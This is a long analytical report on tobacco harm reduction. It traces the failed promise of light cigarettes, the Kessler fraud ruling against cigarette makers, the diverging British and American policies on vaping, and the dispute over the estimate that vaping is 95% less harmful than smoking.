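Public health authorities endorsed lower-tar cigarettes in the 1960s. From 1968 until the late 1970s, the National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette, and tobacco company scientists sat on the committee that advised it, the Tobacco Working Group. The Institute's 2001 review of fifty years of changes in cigarette design was therefore partly a review of its own work.

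The reasoning behind the endorsement was respectable: tar caused cancer, many smokers would not quit, and less tar should mean less cancer. But the authorities had underestimated how strongly smokers would try to maintain their nicotine intake and how well companies could design cigarettes to give low readings on the testing machine. Russell had proposed cutting tar but not nicotine to avoid the first problem, but the market moved only a little in that direction. Between 1968 and 1997 the machine-measured tar yield fell by 44%, but the ratio of tar to nicotine fell by only about 16%. By those figures, smokers who kept taking in the same amount of nicotine would have reduced their tar intake by about a sixth at most.

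Early studies of disease made matters worse by appearing to confirm the benefit. In the late 1960s and 1970s, several found less lung cancer among smokers of filtered and low-tar brands. The Institute suggests two explanations. People who chose these brands were often worried about their health, so more of them may have quit or cut down during the study, and researchers who did not ask about smoking again would have attributed the lower risk to the cigarettes. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to a light brand makes people smoke more, this comparison hides part of the harm.

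National death rates did not fall as promised. Lung cancer deaths among white American men did not peak until 1990, and those among women were still rising in 2001, even though women smoked more of the low-yield brands. Two large American Cancer Society studies, conducted more than twenty years apart, were particularly damaging to the case for low tar. Tar yields fell sharply between the two studies, but the lung cancer risk of smoking rose, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had smoked.

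Donna Shalala, the US health secretary, asked for a review of the evidence in 1999, according to the National Cancer Institute's questions and answers on *Monograph 13*. The Institute concluded that changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Smokers who switched brands of their own accord appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine, and the machine's figures gave them no useful information about what they would take in. The Institute was most concerned about smokers who might otherwise have quit. Companies had marketed light brands to people who were thinking of quitting, and many had switched instead.

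### The Kessler ruling

The US government had sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law written for organized crime. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, heard the case without a jury for nine months. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), she found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she made more than 4,000 findings of fact and called the evidence "overwhelming".

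Judge Kessler found that the companies had distorted the truth about light cigarettes "so as to discourage smokers from quitting", as quoted by CNNMoney (2006). According to *Judge Kessler's Findings*, a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, whose action fund was a party to the case, she found that companies knew smokers used light brands as an excuse for not quitting. She also found that they publicly denied that compensation was nearly complete, despite what they knew. Monograph 13 cites some of the internal evidence. Philip Morris recognized in a 1961 memo that smokers would try to preserve their nicotine intake, and in 1975 it found in its own tests that Marlboro Lights delivered as much tar and nicotine to smokers as ordinary Marlboros.

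Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrections. They asked her to let them keep using the words outside the United States, and she refused in 2007. An appeal court upheld her finding of liability and nearly all her remedies in 2009, but the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that the corrective advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018.

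California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* lists Philip Morris USA (part of Altria), Reynolds American, Lorillard and British American Tobacco among the companies found liable. This matters for the later dispute because Schluger found the same four groups in the e-cigarette business eight years later.

### How far the precedent reaches

The two products differ most in what happens when the user compensates. A smoker who inhaled more from a light cigarette to get the usual nicotine also got the usual tar. A vaper who puffs harder gets more nicotine and more aerosol, including any toxic compounds in it, but no tar from burning tobacco. Compensation can therefore reduce the benefit of vaping, but not through the mechanism that cancelled the benefit of light cigarettes. Compensation may also complicate WHO's advice, since a vaper limited to weaker liquid might inhale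 more aerosol to get the same nicotine.

Measuring people is a better test than measuring the product. Smokers of low-yield and high-yield brands had much the same amount of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in their blood, and this was the strongest sign that the machine was wrong. By contrast, vapers who have stopped smoking have lower levels of several toxicants in their bodies than smokers do. The Campaign's concession about the aerosol would not settle much alone, because a laboratory measurement of a product misled people in the 1960s. Measurements in users are much harder to dismiss on those grounds, but the vaping results apply to people who have stopped smoking, and those who still smoke as well may benefit little.

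The companies' incentives have also changed somewhat. According to the National Cancer Institute, cigarette companies studied filters designed to remove particular poisons and tobacco treated with palladium to reduce carcinogens, but never brought either to market with proof of reduced harm. To sell one cigarette as truly safer, they would have had to admit that the others were dangerous, which they still denied. A company that sells vapes can make that comparison and profit from it, which gives it a reason to develop a less harmful product but also to exaggerate how much less harmful it is.

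So the light cigarette precedent is good evidence for distrusting what tobacco companies say about their own products, though it is poor evidence that vaping is as dangerous as smoking. The companies deceived the public for decades about whether some cigarettes were less harmful than others, and outsiders needed court cases and millions of internal documents to prove it. A claim about relative harm should carry little weight until researchers with no stake in it have checked it.

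The precedent also supports doubt about switching as a substitute for quitting. Light cigarettes did the most harm when smokers who were about to quit switched to them instead. Vapes could likewise harm people who would otherwise have given up nicotine altogether, though the harm would be smaller if vaping really is much safer than smoking. Surveys that count how many smokers have switched cannot show how often this happens, because they do not measure what those smokers would have done without vapes. Health-conscious people may also choose vapes for the same reasons they once chose low-tar brands, so studies that find less disease among vapers will need more care than the early studies of filters received.

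The Institute wrote in 2001 that future nicotine devices might reduce disease, but that the burden of proof must remain with those who claim a benefit, and that proof had to include both the dose people receive and its biological effects. This is a sensible standard for a company that wants to advertise. It is harder for a government to apply, because waiting does no harm if the new product turns out like light cigarettes, but a great deal of harm if the product works.

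Even people who know the light-cigarette history well do not always side with precaution. Neal Benowitz was co-scientific editor of Monograph 13 and wrote its chapter on how smokers compensate. In 2014 he co-wrote, with Glantz, the review that McKee cited in support of WHO's caution. By 2021 he was one of the fifteen past presidents who made the American case for harm reduction.

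## Why British and American health authorities reached opposite verdicts

Governments split over e-cigarettes much as the scientists had, although their advisers were reading the same studies. In August 2015 Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency, told smokers that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking and might help them quit. In December 2018 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on health, declared vaping among young Americans an epidemic.

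### Vapes in the stop-smoking service

Public Health England (PHE) endorsed e-cigarettes in *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review* (2015), based on a review it had commissioned from two London professors, Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek. They found that almost all of Great Britain's 2.6 million adult vapers were smokers or former smokers, and that fewer than 1% of young people who had never smoked were becoming regular vapers. PHE wanted free local stop-smoking services to help anyone who chose to quit with a vape. It also said that vapes would improve public health only to the extent that they helped smokers quit without leading children to start smoking, a condition that later mattered a good deal.

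*Evidence review of e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products 2018* (McNeill, Brose and colleagues, 2018) updated the evidence for PHE. The agency now wanted doctors to prescribe e-cigarettes on the National Health Service (NHS) and the medicines regulator to speed up licensing, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *E-cigarettes should be available on prescription, Public Health England says*. But in November 2021 there was still no licensed e-cigarette on the British market.

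That month NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the NHS, recommended them anyway. It told advisers to present three options as more likely to work: nicotine vapes combined with counselling, the prescription drug varenicline, and a long-acting nicotine product such as a patch used with a short-acting one such as gum. Advisers should tell adults that vaping is "likely to be substantially less harmful than smoking", that there is too little evidence to know about long-term harms, and that they should stop smoking completely. In the same guideline, NICE asked schools to discourage young non-smokers from trying vapes.

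In April 2023 the government went beyond advice and announced "Swap to Stop", a scheme to give a million smokers free vapes to help them switch (Department of Health and Social Care, *How we're cutting smoking and stopping children vaping*, 2023). ADPH's *Smokers urged to swap cigarettes for vapes in world first scheme* (2023), a notice from the association of local public health directors, says this is almost one in five of England's smokers, and that each would get a starter kit and counselling. In the same announcement the government promised a squad to police illicit vapes and an end to the loophole that let companies give children free samples.

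### Warnings for the young

American officials focused first on young people. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy devoted a report to vaping among youth and young adults in December 2016. His successor, Jerome Adams, referred to that report when he declared youth vaping an epidemic, according to Flaherty and Owen's *'Epidemic' of dangerous youth e-cigarette, vaping use, surgeon general declares* (2018).

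In *Surgeon General's Advisory on E-cigarette Use Among Youth*, Adams (2018) wrote that vaping among high school students had risen from 11.7% to 20.8% in one year. He blamed new devices, above all Juul, whose typical pod held about as much nicotine as twenty cigarettes. About two-thirds of Juul users aged 15 to 24 did not know that it always contained nicotine. Adams urged states and towns to restrict flavours, use price policies and extend smoke-free rules to vapes. In his only sentence on adult smokers, he allowed that switching completely might reduce their risk but added that most adult vapers also smoked.

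The CDC, the federal public health agency, had taken a similar position. *Evidence, Policy, and E-Cigarettes* (Green, Bayer and Fairchild, 2016), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a public CDC session on e-cigarettes at which all five speakers concentrated on possible risks. None mentioned that e-cigarettes might help the poor and marginalized groups who smoke most.

Neither country was unanimous. In Britain, twelve health organizations defended PHE, but the editors of *The Lancet* thought PHE had failed in its duty to protect the nation's health. McKee (2016), in a letter, called it misleading to speak of an English consensus when many in the health community still had reservations. In the United States, Truth Initiative supported PHE's report. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), planned to ease the rules for e-cigarette makers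 while cutting the nicotine in cigarettes until they could no longer satisfy smokers, according to The BMJ's *E-cigarettes are beneficial in short term but longer forecast is uncertain* (2018).

Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also wrote to the journal, objecting that Green and colleagues had misrepresented his organization. It had repeatedly accepted that vapes might benefit public health if the FDA regulated them properly and companies marketed them responsibly to smokers who could not otherwise quit. Green and colleagues replied that many American groups claimed to support harm reduction but in practice endorsed "prohibition by regulation". Myers was right that asking for regulation is not absolutism. But a government agency in England told smokers that switching was a good idea, while American smokers would have had trouble finding that message in what the CDC or the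 Surgeon General emphasized.

### Two reviews in one winter

The best comparison of how the two countries read the evidence comes from early 2018, when each produced a major review within a few weeks. *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes* (2018), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined more than 800 studies at the FDA's request. The committee graded the evidence for each conclusion as "no available evidence", "insufficient", "limited", "moderate", "substantial" or "conclusive". PHE's review by McNeill and colleagues followed in February. *Evaluating evidence of e-cig risks and benefits*, Mitchell's summary for Texas A&M University of research done partly there, describes how the two reviews compare.

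| | National Academies | Public Health England |
|---|---|---|
| Switching completely | Conclusive evidence of less exposure to many toxicants | Smokers should switch, despite some remaining uncertainty |
| Quitting | Limited evidence that vapes help | Evidence strong enough to justify NHS prescriptions |
| Young people | Substantial evidence that vaping increases the risk of ever smoking | Evidence does not justify the fear of a gateway |
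| Bystanders | Vaping adds nicotine and particles to indoor air, probably less than smoking does | No evidence of health risks |

The reviewers disagreed least about smokers who switched completely to e-cigarettes and most about people who did not smoke. The National Academies' committee thought e-cigarettes "likely to be far less harmful" than cigarettes, which was close to what PHE had been telling the public.

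*The e-cigarette debate* (Fairchild, Bayer and Lee, 2019) argues that each body's priorities decided what it accepted as evidence. The Academies wanted above all to protect non-smokers, so they looked for the evidence that could best establish cause and treated clinical trials as the gold standard. PHE wanted to reduce disease among current smokers, and gave population trends, such as changes in smoking rates as vaping spread, as much weight as clinical trials.

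This is persuasive about priorities but less so about standards of proof. Researchers cannot ethically assign teenagers to vape, so the Academies' conclusion about young people must rest on observational studies. The committee still rated that evidence "substantial", two grades above the evidence that vapes help smokers quit. It may have applied a stricter test to benefits than to harms. But it also found the observational studies on quitting mixed, and mixed results can justify a low grade whatever a reviewer's priorities. The committee acknowledged that grading always involves "a great deal of expert judgment".

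A more mundane reason is that the reviewers worked for different clients. A 2009 American law requires makers of tobacco products introduced since February 2007, such as e-cigarettes, to show a net benefit to the health of the whole population, including non-users. A product that is safer for each user can fail this test if it attracts enough new users or discourages enough smokers from quitting. A committee advising the FDA therefore had to ask about young non-smokers. PHE had a mission to reduce health inequalities, which in England meant helping poorer smokers.

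The time horizon matters too. When smokers quit, their health improves fairly soon, while a teenager who starts smoking may not fall ill for decades. In the committee's modelling, if vapes increase quitting, they produce a net benefit in the short run, but after fifty years the benefit is much smaller, and under some assumptions it becomes a loss. Two officials could accept every number in that model and still want different policies if one cares most about people already at risk of lung cancer and the other cares most about today's fourteen-year-olds.

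Both sides could also quote the Academies in good faith. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids repeated the finding that vapes were likely to be far less harmful than cigarettes, then blamed the FDA's failure to regulate vapes for what was still unknown about them.

### What made the difference

Green and colleagues trace the British position to drug policy. In 1926 the government's Rolleston Committee concluded that addiction was an illness and that doctors could sometimes prescribe small doses of a drug to prevent withdrawal. When HIV began to spread among people who inject drugs, the first British government report on the subject encouraged safer injecting. The United States preferred prohibition and for decades refused to supply narcotics to addicts as treatment.

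A country can accept harm reduction for heroin and reject it for nicotine. McKee pointed to Australia, where the adult smoking rate had fallen below 13% without e-cigarettes. He admired the country's drug strategy for combining harm reduction with efforts to reduce supply and demand. He had also chaired a committee of the Open Society Foundations, which fund harm reduction for drug users.

A narrower version of this explanation is more convincing. When e-cigarettes arrived, British officials could turn to a well-placed group of experts who had been waiting for such a product. Russell did his research at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, and McNeill and three of her five co-authors on the 2015 review worked at the same institute, since renamed. The Royal College of Physicians and ASH had both accepted the idea of a cleaner alternative to cigarettes before e-cigarettes were common.

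The NHS probably affected what officials could do more than what they believed. Its stop-smoking advisers can give vapes only to smokers and can offer counselling as well. PHE noted early signs that smokers who combined the two had some of the highest rates of quitting. Without a national service of this kind, health authorities that recommend vapes rely more on companies to reach smokers, and the companies' advertisements also reach teenagers.

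European law gave British officials another safeguard. From May 2016 the Tobacco Products Directive limited vaping liquid to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre and banned advertising for it on television and radio, in newspapers and online. The original American Juul had about 59 milligrams per millilitre. So when Juul spread through American schools, British officials could reasonably think their rules made the same thing less likely in Britain.

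But the limits took effect nine months after PHE's endorsement, so they explain why Britain kept its position in 2018 better than why it adopted that position in the first place. They also protected children less than they seemed to. When vaping rose among British teenagers in the early 2020s, many of them used disposables that complied with the nicotine limit.

American officials were also cautious before Juul became successful, though not before young people began vaping. By Adams's figures, use among American school students increased by 900% between 2011 and 2015. The surveys British officials had in 2015 showed almost no regular vaping among young people who had never smoked. Some of this contrast comes from how researchers counted. The American surveys count any student who has vaped in the past thirty days, including those who smoke, while PHE's figure of under 1% covers only regular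 use by those who had never smoked. Even so, officials in the two countries were partly responding to different facts.

Judge Kessler's findings of fraud gave American campaigners a further reason for suspicion, and Myers complained that vape companies were using tactics that had long made cigarettes appealing to children. This history helps explain the tone of the American debate, but it cannot explain the verdict by itself, because ASH also fiercely opposed the tobacco industry. Distrust of the companies is a reason to control how they sell vapes, and a government can do that whether or not it tells smokers to switch.

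### The contrast fades

The two governments' positions have since moved towards each other. The US health department laid off the staff of the CDC's smoking office in April 2025, which removed one of the main official sources of warnings about vaping. The FDA has also become less strict, and it authorized Juul's products that July.

Britain has moved the other way and tightened its rules on vaping. It banned disposable vapes in June 2025, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. According to Hart's *Tobacco And Vapes Act 2026 Becomes Law* (2026), the Act creates a licensing scheme for retailers and gives ministers powers over the packaging, branding and display of vapes. Its best-known provision, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009.

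The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* lists the Act's first rules on selling and promoting vapes, which took effect on 29 October 2026. Shops may no longer sell nicotine-free vapes or nicotine pouches to under-18s (selling them nicotine vapes was already illegal), and adults may not buy any of these products for them. The rules also ban vending machine sales, promotional giveaways and substantial discounts. The government plans a comprehensive ban on advertising and sponsorship from 1 June 2027, and is considering restrictions on flavours, packaging and displays, and on where people may vape.

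Much of this would please the precautionary camp, but the Act still treats cigarettes as worse than vapes. Someone born in 2009 can never legally buy cigarettes in Britain but can buy vapes at eighteen. The ban on giveaways has one exemption, for arrangements made by a public authority, so a stop-smoking service can still hand out free vapes (Lewis Silkin, *Under-18 Sales Ban Extended To Nicotine Products And All Vapes*, 2026). On the day the rules took effect, the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, repeated that vaping is less harmful than smoking and can help adults quit, and that children and adult non-smokers should never vape.

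Some supporters of harm reduction think Britain is now going too far in restricting vaping. Adebisi, Polosa and George (2026), in *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain*, cite official figures showing that in 2024, for the first time, more adults vaped (10.0%) than smoked (9.1%). They fear that the ban on disposables removed a cheap and simple first step for poorer smokers. (Polosa has received grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, the industry-funded body that Derek Yach used to run.) This is plausible, but the 2024 figures predate the ban and can't be used to judge its effect.

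The new tax on vaping liquid raises a similar problem. In its autumn 2024 budget, the government announced a duty of £2.20 per 10 millilitres from 1 October 2026. To keep vaping cheaper than smoking, it also announced a tobacco duty increase on the same day of £2.20 per hundred cigarettes, or 44 pence on a pack of twenty. A smoker who switches will still save money, but a bottle of liquid often costs only a few pounds, so the price of vaping rises by a far larger percentage than the price of smoking.

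## How much less harmful vaping is than smoking

In August 2015, Public Health England (PHE) said in a headline that vaping was "95% less harmful" than smoking. The figure comes from a meeting in London in July 2013, where twelve people scored nicotine products for the harm they do. Neither PHE nor the two professors it commissioned had measured it. Much of the argument since then has been about whether scores from a meeting can count as evidence.

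### Twelve experts and fourteen harms

The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the psychopharmacologist David Nutt founded in 2010, chose the panel. Nutt sat on it with specialists in toxicology, medicine, law and policy, one of them from ASH. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the panel's method, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which is a way to compare things that differ in several respects and have no common unit of measurement.

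The panel compared twelve products, including cigarettes, cigars, water pipes, snus, e-cigarettes and nicotine patches. It scored them on fourteen kinds of harm, seven to the user, such as death, illness, dependence and loss of income, and seven to other people, such as injury (which includes the effects of second-hand smoke), crime and economic cost. For each kind of harm, the most harmful product scored 100 and a harmless one would score 0, so a score of 50 meant half as harmful as the worst product.

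The panel couldn't simply add up these scores, because the worst product for crime may do far less damage than the worst product for disease. So it weighted each criterion by how large the gap was between the most and least harmful products and how much that gap mattered, a method called swing weighting. Illness caused directly by the product got the largest weight among harms to users. Economic cost got the largest among harms to others, and the panel judged it 70% as important as that illness. Scaled to total 100, the weights came to 67 for harms to users and 33 for harms to others.

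A product's total harm is then a weighted average:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₄s₁₄

Here s is the product's score on a criterion, and w is that criterion's share of the total weight. Cigarettes scored 99.6 overall, small cigars 67, pipes 22, water pipes 14, snus 5, e-cigarettes 4 and nicotine replacement therapy about 2.

Some of the scores for harm to others depended on how many people in the world used the product. This explains the odd result for small cigars, which burn tobacco much as cigarettes do. Cigarettes scored high partly because they were popular, and e-cigarettes may have scored low partly because few people vaped in 2013. The 4% therefore doesn't compare one vaper's risk with one smoker's.

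A better comparison counts only harm to users. Products other than cigarettes scored almost nothing for harm to others, so nearly all of the e-cigarette's four points must be harm to users. Four is about 6% of the cigarette's 67 points for harm to users, which is close to PHE's 5%.

### Weights and scores

Suppose cigarettes score 100 for both disease and dependence, and a vape scores 2 for disease and 40 for dependence. With these invented scores, the overall harm of vaping relative to smoking depends heavily on the weight given to each criterion.

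| Weight on disease | Weight on dependence | Vape's total | Less harmful than cigarettes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3.9 | 96% |
| 80% | 20% | 9.6 | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 21 | 79% |

The facts about vaping are the same in every row. The answer changes only because people disagree about how bad addiction is, and someone who thinks mainly of fourteen-year-olds will probably choose a row nearer the bottom.

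Wrong scores are a more serious problem because changing the weights cannot correct them. If the true disease score were 20, the total in the top row would be 21 instead of 3.9, and no weights could bring it below 20.

Nutt and colleagues called the weights value judgements and suggested consulting the public about them. They acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" for most of the scores for most of the products, and wrote that understanding of the hazards of e-cigarettes was at a very early stage. They also said that they had used no formal criterion to recruit the experts.

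### How the estimate became a headline

In their 2015 review for PHE, Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek wrote that most of the chemicals that cause smoking-related disease are absent from vapour, and that those present pose limited danger. They added that the earlier estimate of "around 95% safer" still appeared reasonable, citing the panel's paper and a 2014 briefing for a parliamentary group on pharmacy. Simon Chapman, an Australian public health professor and a critic of vaping, complained in *The dirty dozen* (2019) that PHE never showed how anyone had calculated the figure. He also noted that, according to the briefing itself, the precise extent of harm from long-term use was not known.

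Public Health England also published a note by the review team on the evidence for the estimate. Vapourholics' *Submission No. 15*, a vape seller's evidence to an Australian parliament, appears to repeat the note's reasoning that the harmful constituents of smoke are either absent from vapour or, if present, mostly at much lower levels. This is a better argument than the panel's scores, because chemists can check it. But it concerns the contents of the aerosol, and estimating a percentage of lifetime harm from those takes several more steps.

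In 2016 the Royal College of Physicians said nobody could quantify the long-term risks of vaping precisely, but that they were unlikely to exceed 5% of those of smoking and might well be substantially lower. PHE had offered a best estimate, whereas the College set a probable ceiling. The College claimed less about the exact number but more about the worst case, which only decades of use can fully test. In 2018 McNeill and colleagues also moved from "around" to "at least" 95% less harmful, and defended the figure as a good way to communicate how large the difference was.

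### The dispute over the panel

*E-cigarettes: Public Health England's evidence-based confusion* (2015), an editorial in *The Lancet*, called the panel's work an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for national advice. It objected that neither PHE nor its reviewers had passed on the panel's own warnings. It also questioned the funding, which came from a company called Euroswiss Health. An Italian anti-smoking league supported the research, and one panellist, Riccardo Polosa, was the league's chief scientific adviser and had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor. The journal that published the panel's paper had added a note that another panellist, Karl Fagerström, had connections with a company associated with British American Tobacco.

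Martin McKee and another public health professor, Simon Capewell, followed with a *BMJ* article questioning how solid the evidence was. They wrote that directors of public health needed advice free from any suspicion of vested interests, and they invoked the precautionary principle to argue for tighter restrictions. In *Ann McNeill and colleagues reply to Martin McKee and Simon Capewell*, McNeill, Brose and colleagues (2015) called the remark about vested interests offensive. They wrote that they had never taken tobacco or e-cigarette money and that their critics had done no research on nicotine dependence or quitting. That is a fair defence of the reviewers' integrity, but it doesn't make the panel's estimate more precise.

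In a post that September, Public Health England argued that it had to set out a position because the question was complex. One response published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, used the precautionary principle to argue against new restrictions, as Abrams and colleagues later did.

The panel answered the editors in Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016), *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*. It argued that the lack of evidence applied to other products, since the harm of cigarettes was well documented. It also argued that the scarcity of reports of serious harm from e-cigarettes was itself evidence, since millions of people had bought them since 2006. This second argument is reasonable for poisoning or sudden illness but much weaker for lung cancer, because hardly any cases would have appeared by 2013 even if vaping caused it.

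According to the panel, Euroswiss Health had declared that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and neither funder had influenced the process. The panel also said that a neutral facilitator had made members defend their scores with studies, data or experience, which limited the effect any one biased member could have. When the panel varied the scores and weights, the results changed little.

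The facilitator helped protect against one person's bias, but less so against an opinion that most of the panel shared. Polosa and David Balfour, another panellist, later argued for harm reduction in print. How stable the results are also depends on how far the panel varied the scores. If every score for vaping is low, small changes to them will still give a low total.

### Changed devices

The critics who returned to the figure in 2020 focused on what had happened since the meeting. Eissenberg, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2020), in *Invalidity of an Oft-Cited Estimate of the Relative Harms of Electronic Cigarettes*, called the figure a "factoid", meaning an unreliable claim that people repeat until it passes for fact. Chapman was one of the six authors.

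*An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are '95% safer' is not valid*, a VCU News release from Thomas Eissenberg's own university, summarizes their reasons. Some newer devices had 10 to 20 times the power of most models on sale in 2013 and produced more aerosol. Nicotine salts had made it tolerable to inhale liquids with more than 60 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. Thousands of flavourings used chemicals that are safe to eat but had unknown effects on the lungs. Studies had also linked vaping to wheezing, higher blood pressure and changes in how blood vessels and platelets work, which may be early signs of heart disease.

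This objection seems right, because the panel could not have scored products that did not yet exist, but it doesn't show that the true figure has become worse. A powerful tank device produces more aerosol, but a small pod with strong liquid may satisfy its user with less aerosol. Eissenberg and colleagues also criticized the estimate on the grounds that more people now vape and some vapers go on to smoke. Both facts matter to public health, but neither changes how much risk a smoker avoids by switching.

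Eissenberg went further in the release, saying that nobody knew whether vaping was less lethal than smoking, as lethal, or more so. This is hard to reconcile with his own editorial. *The e-cig emperor is naked* (Glantz, 2020) quotes the editorial as saying there is "little doubt" that people who only vape are unlikely to die of lung cancer caused by two important groups of carcinogens in tobacco smoke, tobacco-specific nitrosamines and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. Glantz countered with an experiment in which mice exposed to e-cigarette aerosol developed lung and bladder cancer. That result is a reason to keep looking for a cancer risk in people, but it doesn't show how large any such risk would be.

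Some researchers have tried to confirm the estimate independently. *A Comparative Health Risk Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Conventional Cigarettes* (2017) supported PHE's figure using what it described as a different method. But it still scored products on the panel's criteria, and it warned that its scores for e-cigarettes were probably biased towards low risk because little was known about long-term effects.

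### Toxicants in the body

Researchers can avoid most of these judgements by testing blood, urine or breath for biomarkers, which are traces of the substances a person has taken in. *Nicotine, Carcinogen, and Toxin Exposure in Long-Term E-Cigarette and Nicotine Replacement Therapy Users* (Shahab, Goniewicz and colleagues, 2017) compared 181 British smokers and former smokers. Those who had switched completely to vaping took in roughly as much nicotine as smokers but had substantially lower levels of the carcinogens and toxins tested. People who both vaped and smoked showed no such reduction.

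*Comparison of Nicotine and Toxicant Exposure in Users of Electronic Cigarettes and Combustible Cigarettes* (Goniewicz, Smith and colleagues, 2018) found much the same pattern in samples from more than 5,000 American adults. People who only vaped had levels 10% to 98% lower than smokers did, depending on the substance. The largest reduction was in NNAL, a breakdown product of a nitrosamine that causes lung cancer. For several substances, people who only smoked had levels 10% to 36% lower than dual users did.

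It follows from this study that a smoker who takes up vaping and keeps smoking as much as before should expect little benefit. The study doesn't establish that adding vaping makes smoking worse, because heavier smokers may be more likely to try vaping, and among the dual users, toxicant levels rose with how often they smoked.

The range from 10% to 98% also shows that no single percentage can describe exposure. Metals are probably the main exception to vapers' lower exposure. One systematic review found that levels of most metals in vapers' bodies were similar to or higher than those in smokers.

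Researchers can also estimate cancer risk from emissions, by multiplying the amount of each known carcinogen in the aerosol by its potency (the lifetime cancer risk per unit inhaled) and adding up the results. *Comparing the cancer potencies of emissions from vapourised nicotine products including e-cigarettes with those of tobacco smoke* (Stephens, 2018) found that emissions from most e-cigarettes had less than 1% of the cancer potency of tobacco smoke. A minority had far higher potencies, often because the coil received too much power. The method can only count chemicals whose amount and potency are known, which excludes many flavourings.

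Cancer is also the disease for which vapes are likely to compare best with cigarettes. *Cancer potencies and margin of exposure used for comparative risk assessment* (2020), by scientists at Philip Morris International, estimated other risks by comparing the dose at which a substance begins to do harm with the dose a user receives. A smaller margin between the two means greater concern. Including nicotine reduced the overall margin by only 4.2% for cigarettes, but by 61% to 95% for e-cigarettes. By this method, nicotine accounts for much of the risk that remains after switching. The result is notable because the company sells nicotine, but the method cannot predict how many people will fall ill.

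### From exposure to harm

In 2021, researchers in New Zealand and Australia used biomarkers to estimate a single figure for how harmful vaping is relative to smoking. They matched toxicants to diseases, such as nitrosamines to cancer, and assumed that vapers' risk of each disease was lower than smokers' by the same proportion as their toxicant levels. On average, vapers' levels were 28% of smokers' for the toxicants linked to respiratory disease, 35% for cardiovascular disease and 42% for cancer. The researchers weighted these figures by how much ill health each disease causes and concluded that vaping was about a third as harmful as smoking. They thought this was probably an upper limit, because smoke contains many more harmful substances that they had not counted.

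A year later, Wilson, Summers and colleagues (2022) withdrew the figure in *Correction*, explaining that their five studies covered only seven biomarkers and left out fine particles, formaldehyde and toxic metals. Juul had funded one of the studies and Altria another. In one trial, when they counted only the vapers whose tests confirmed they were not smoking, ten people remained. They now thought it was too early to put any number on the relative harm.

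Their assumption that harm is proportional to exposure is doubtful too, especially for heart disease. Light smoking and second-hand smoke raise the risk of heart disease far more than they would if risk were proportional to dose. If this also applies to vaping, a vaper could take in 90% less of a toxicant but reduce the resulting risk of heart disease by much less than 90%. Any attempt to derive the 95% figure from the contents of the aerosol has the same problem.

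### Disease in people who vape

Studies that count cases of disease avoid that assumption. *Population-Based Disease Odds for E-Cigarettes and Dual Use versus Cigarettes* (Glantz, Nguyen and Oliveira da Silva, 2024) pooled 107 studies. Compared with smokers, vapers had 0.53 times the odds of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and 0.84 times the odds of asthma. The ratios for cardiovascular disease and stroke were 0.81 and 0.73, but neither differed reliably from 1. For every disease examined, people who both vaped and smoked had odds 20% to 41% higher than people who only smoked. If these ratios measured the effects of vaping, even calling it 50% less harmful than smoking would overstate the difference.

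Surveys can make vaping look more harmful than it is, because most adult vapers used to smoke, often for decades. Suppose that 2% of people who never smoked have heart disease, compared with 6% of smokers and 5% of those who smoked for years and then stopped. Suppose also that vaping is completely harmless, and that 80% of vapers are former smokers and the rest never smoked. Then 4.4% of vapers will have heart disease, and their odds of having it will be 0.72 times those of smokers, even though vaping caused none of it.

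Researchers try to adjust for past smoking, but "former smoker" covers both someone who smoked for two years and someone who smoked for forty. *E-Cigarettes and Respiratory Disease* (Kenkel, Mathios and Wang, 2020) re-examined an earlier study, co-written by Glantz, that had linked vaping with lung disease. It reproduced the earlier result but no longer found evidence of a link when it controlled for smoking history in more detail. Illness can also lead people to vape, since a smoker who develops a bad cough has a good reason to switch.

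These problems don't prove that vaping is safe, and Glantz's ratios may still be a useful warning to older smokers, because switching at sixty does not undo the damage from forty years of smoking. *How effective are electronic cigarettes for reducing respiratory and cardiovascular risk* (2020) found much the same pattern. Smokers who had switched had about 40% lower odds of respiratory problems than those who kept smoking, but no lower odds of cardiovascular problems. The paper cautioned that nearly all of its evidence came from a few weak studies.

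A broader review, *Electronic cigarettes and health outcomes* (2023), found the effects on cancer and cardiovascular disease uncertain. It drew on eight major reviews and 189 further studies, after excluding 86 publications whose designs could not show cause and effect. In *Nicotine vaping in England*, another broad review, led from King's College London, McNeill, Simonavičius and colleagues (2022) concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking "in the short and medium term". They also stressed that it is not risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked.

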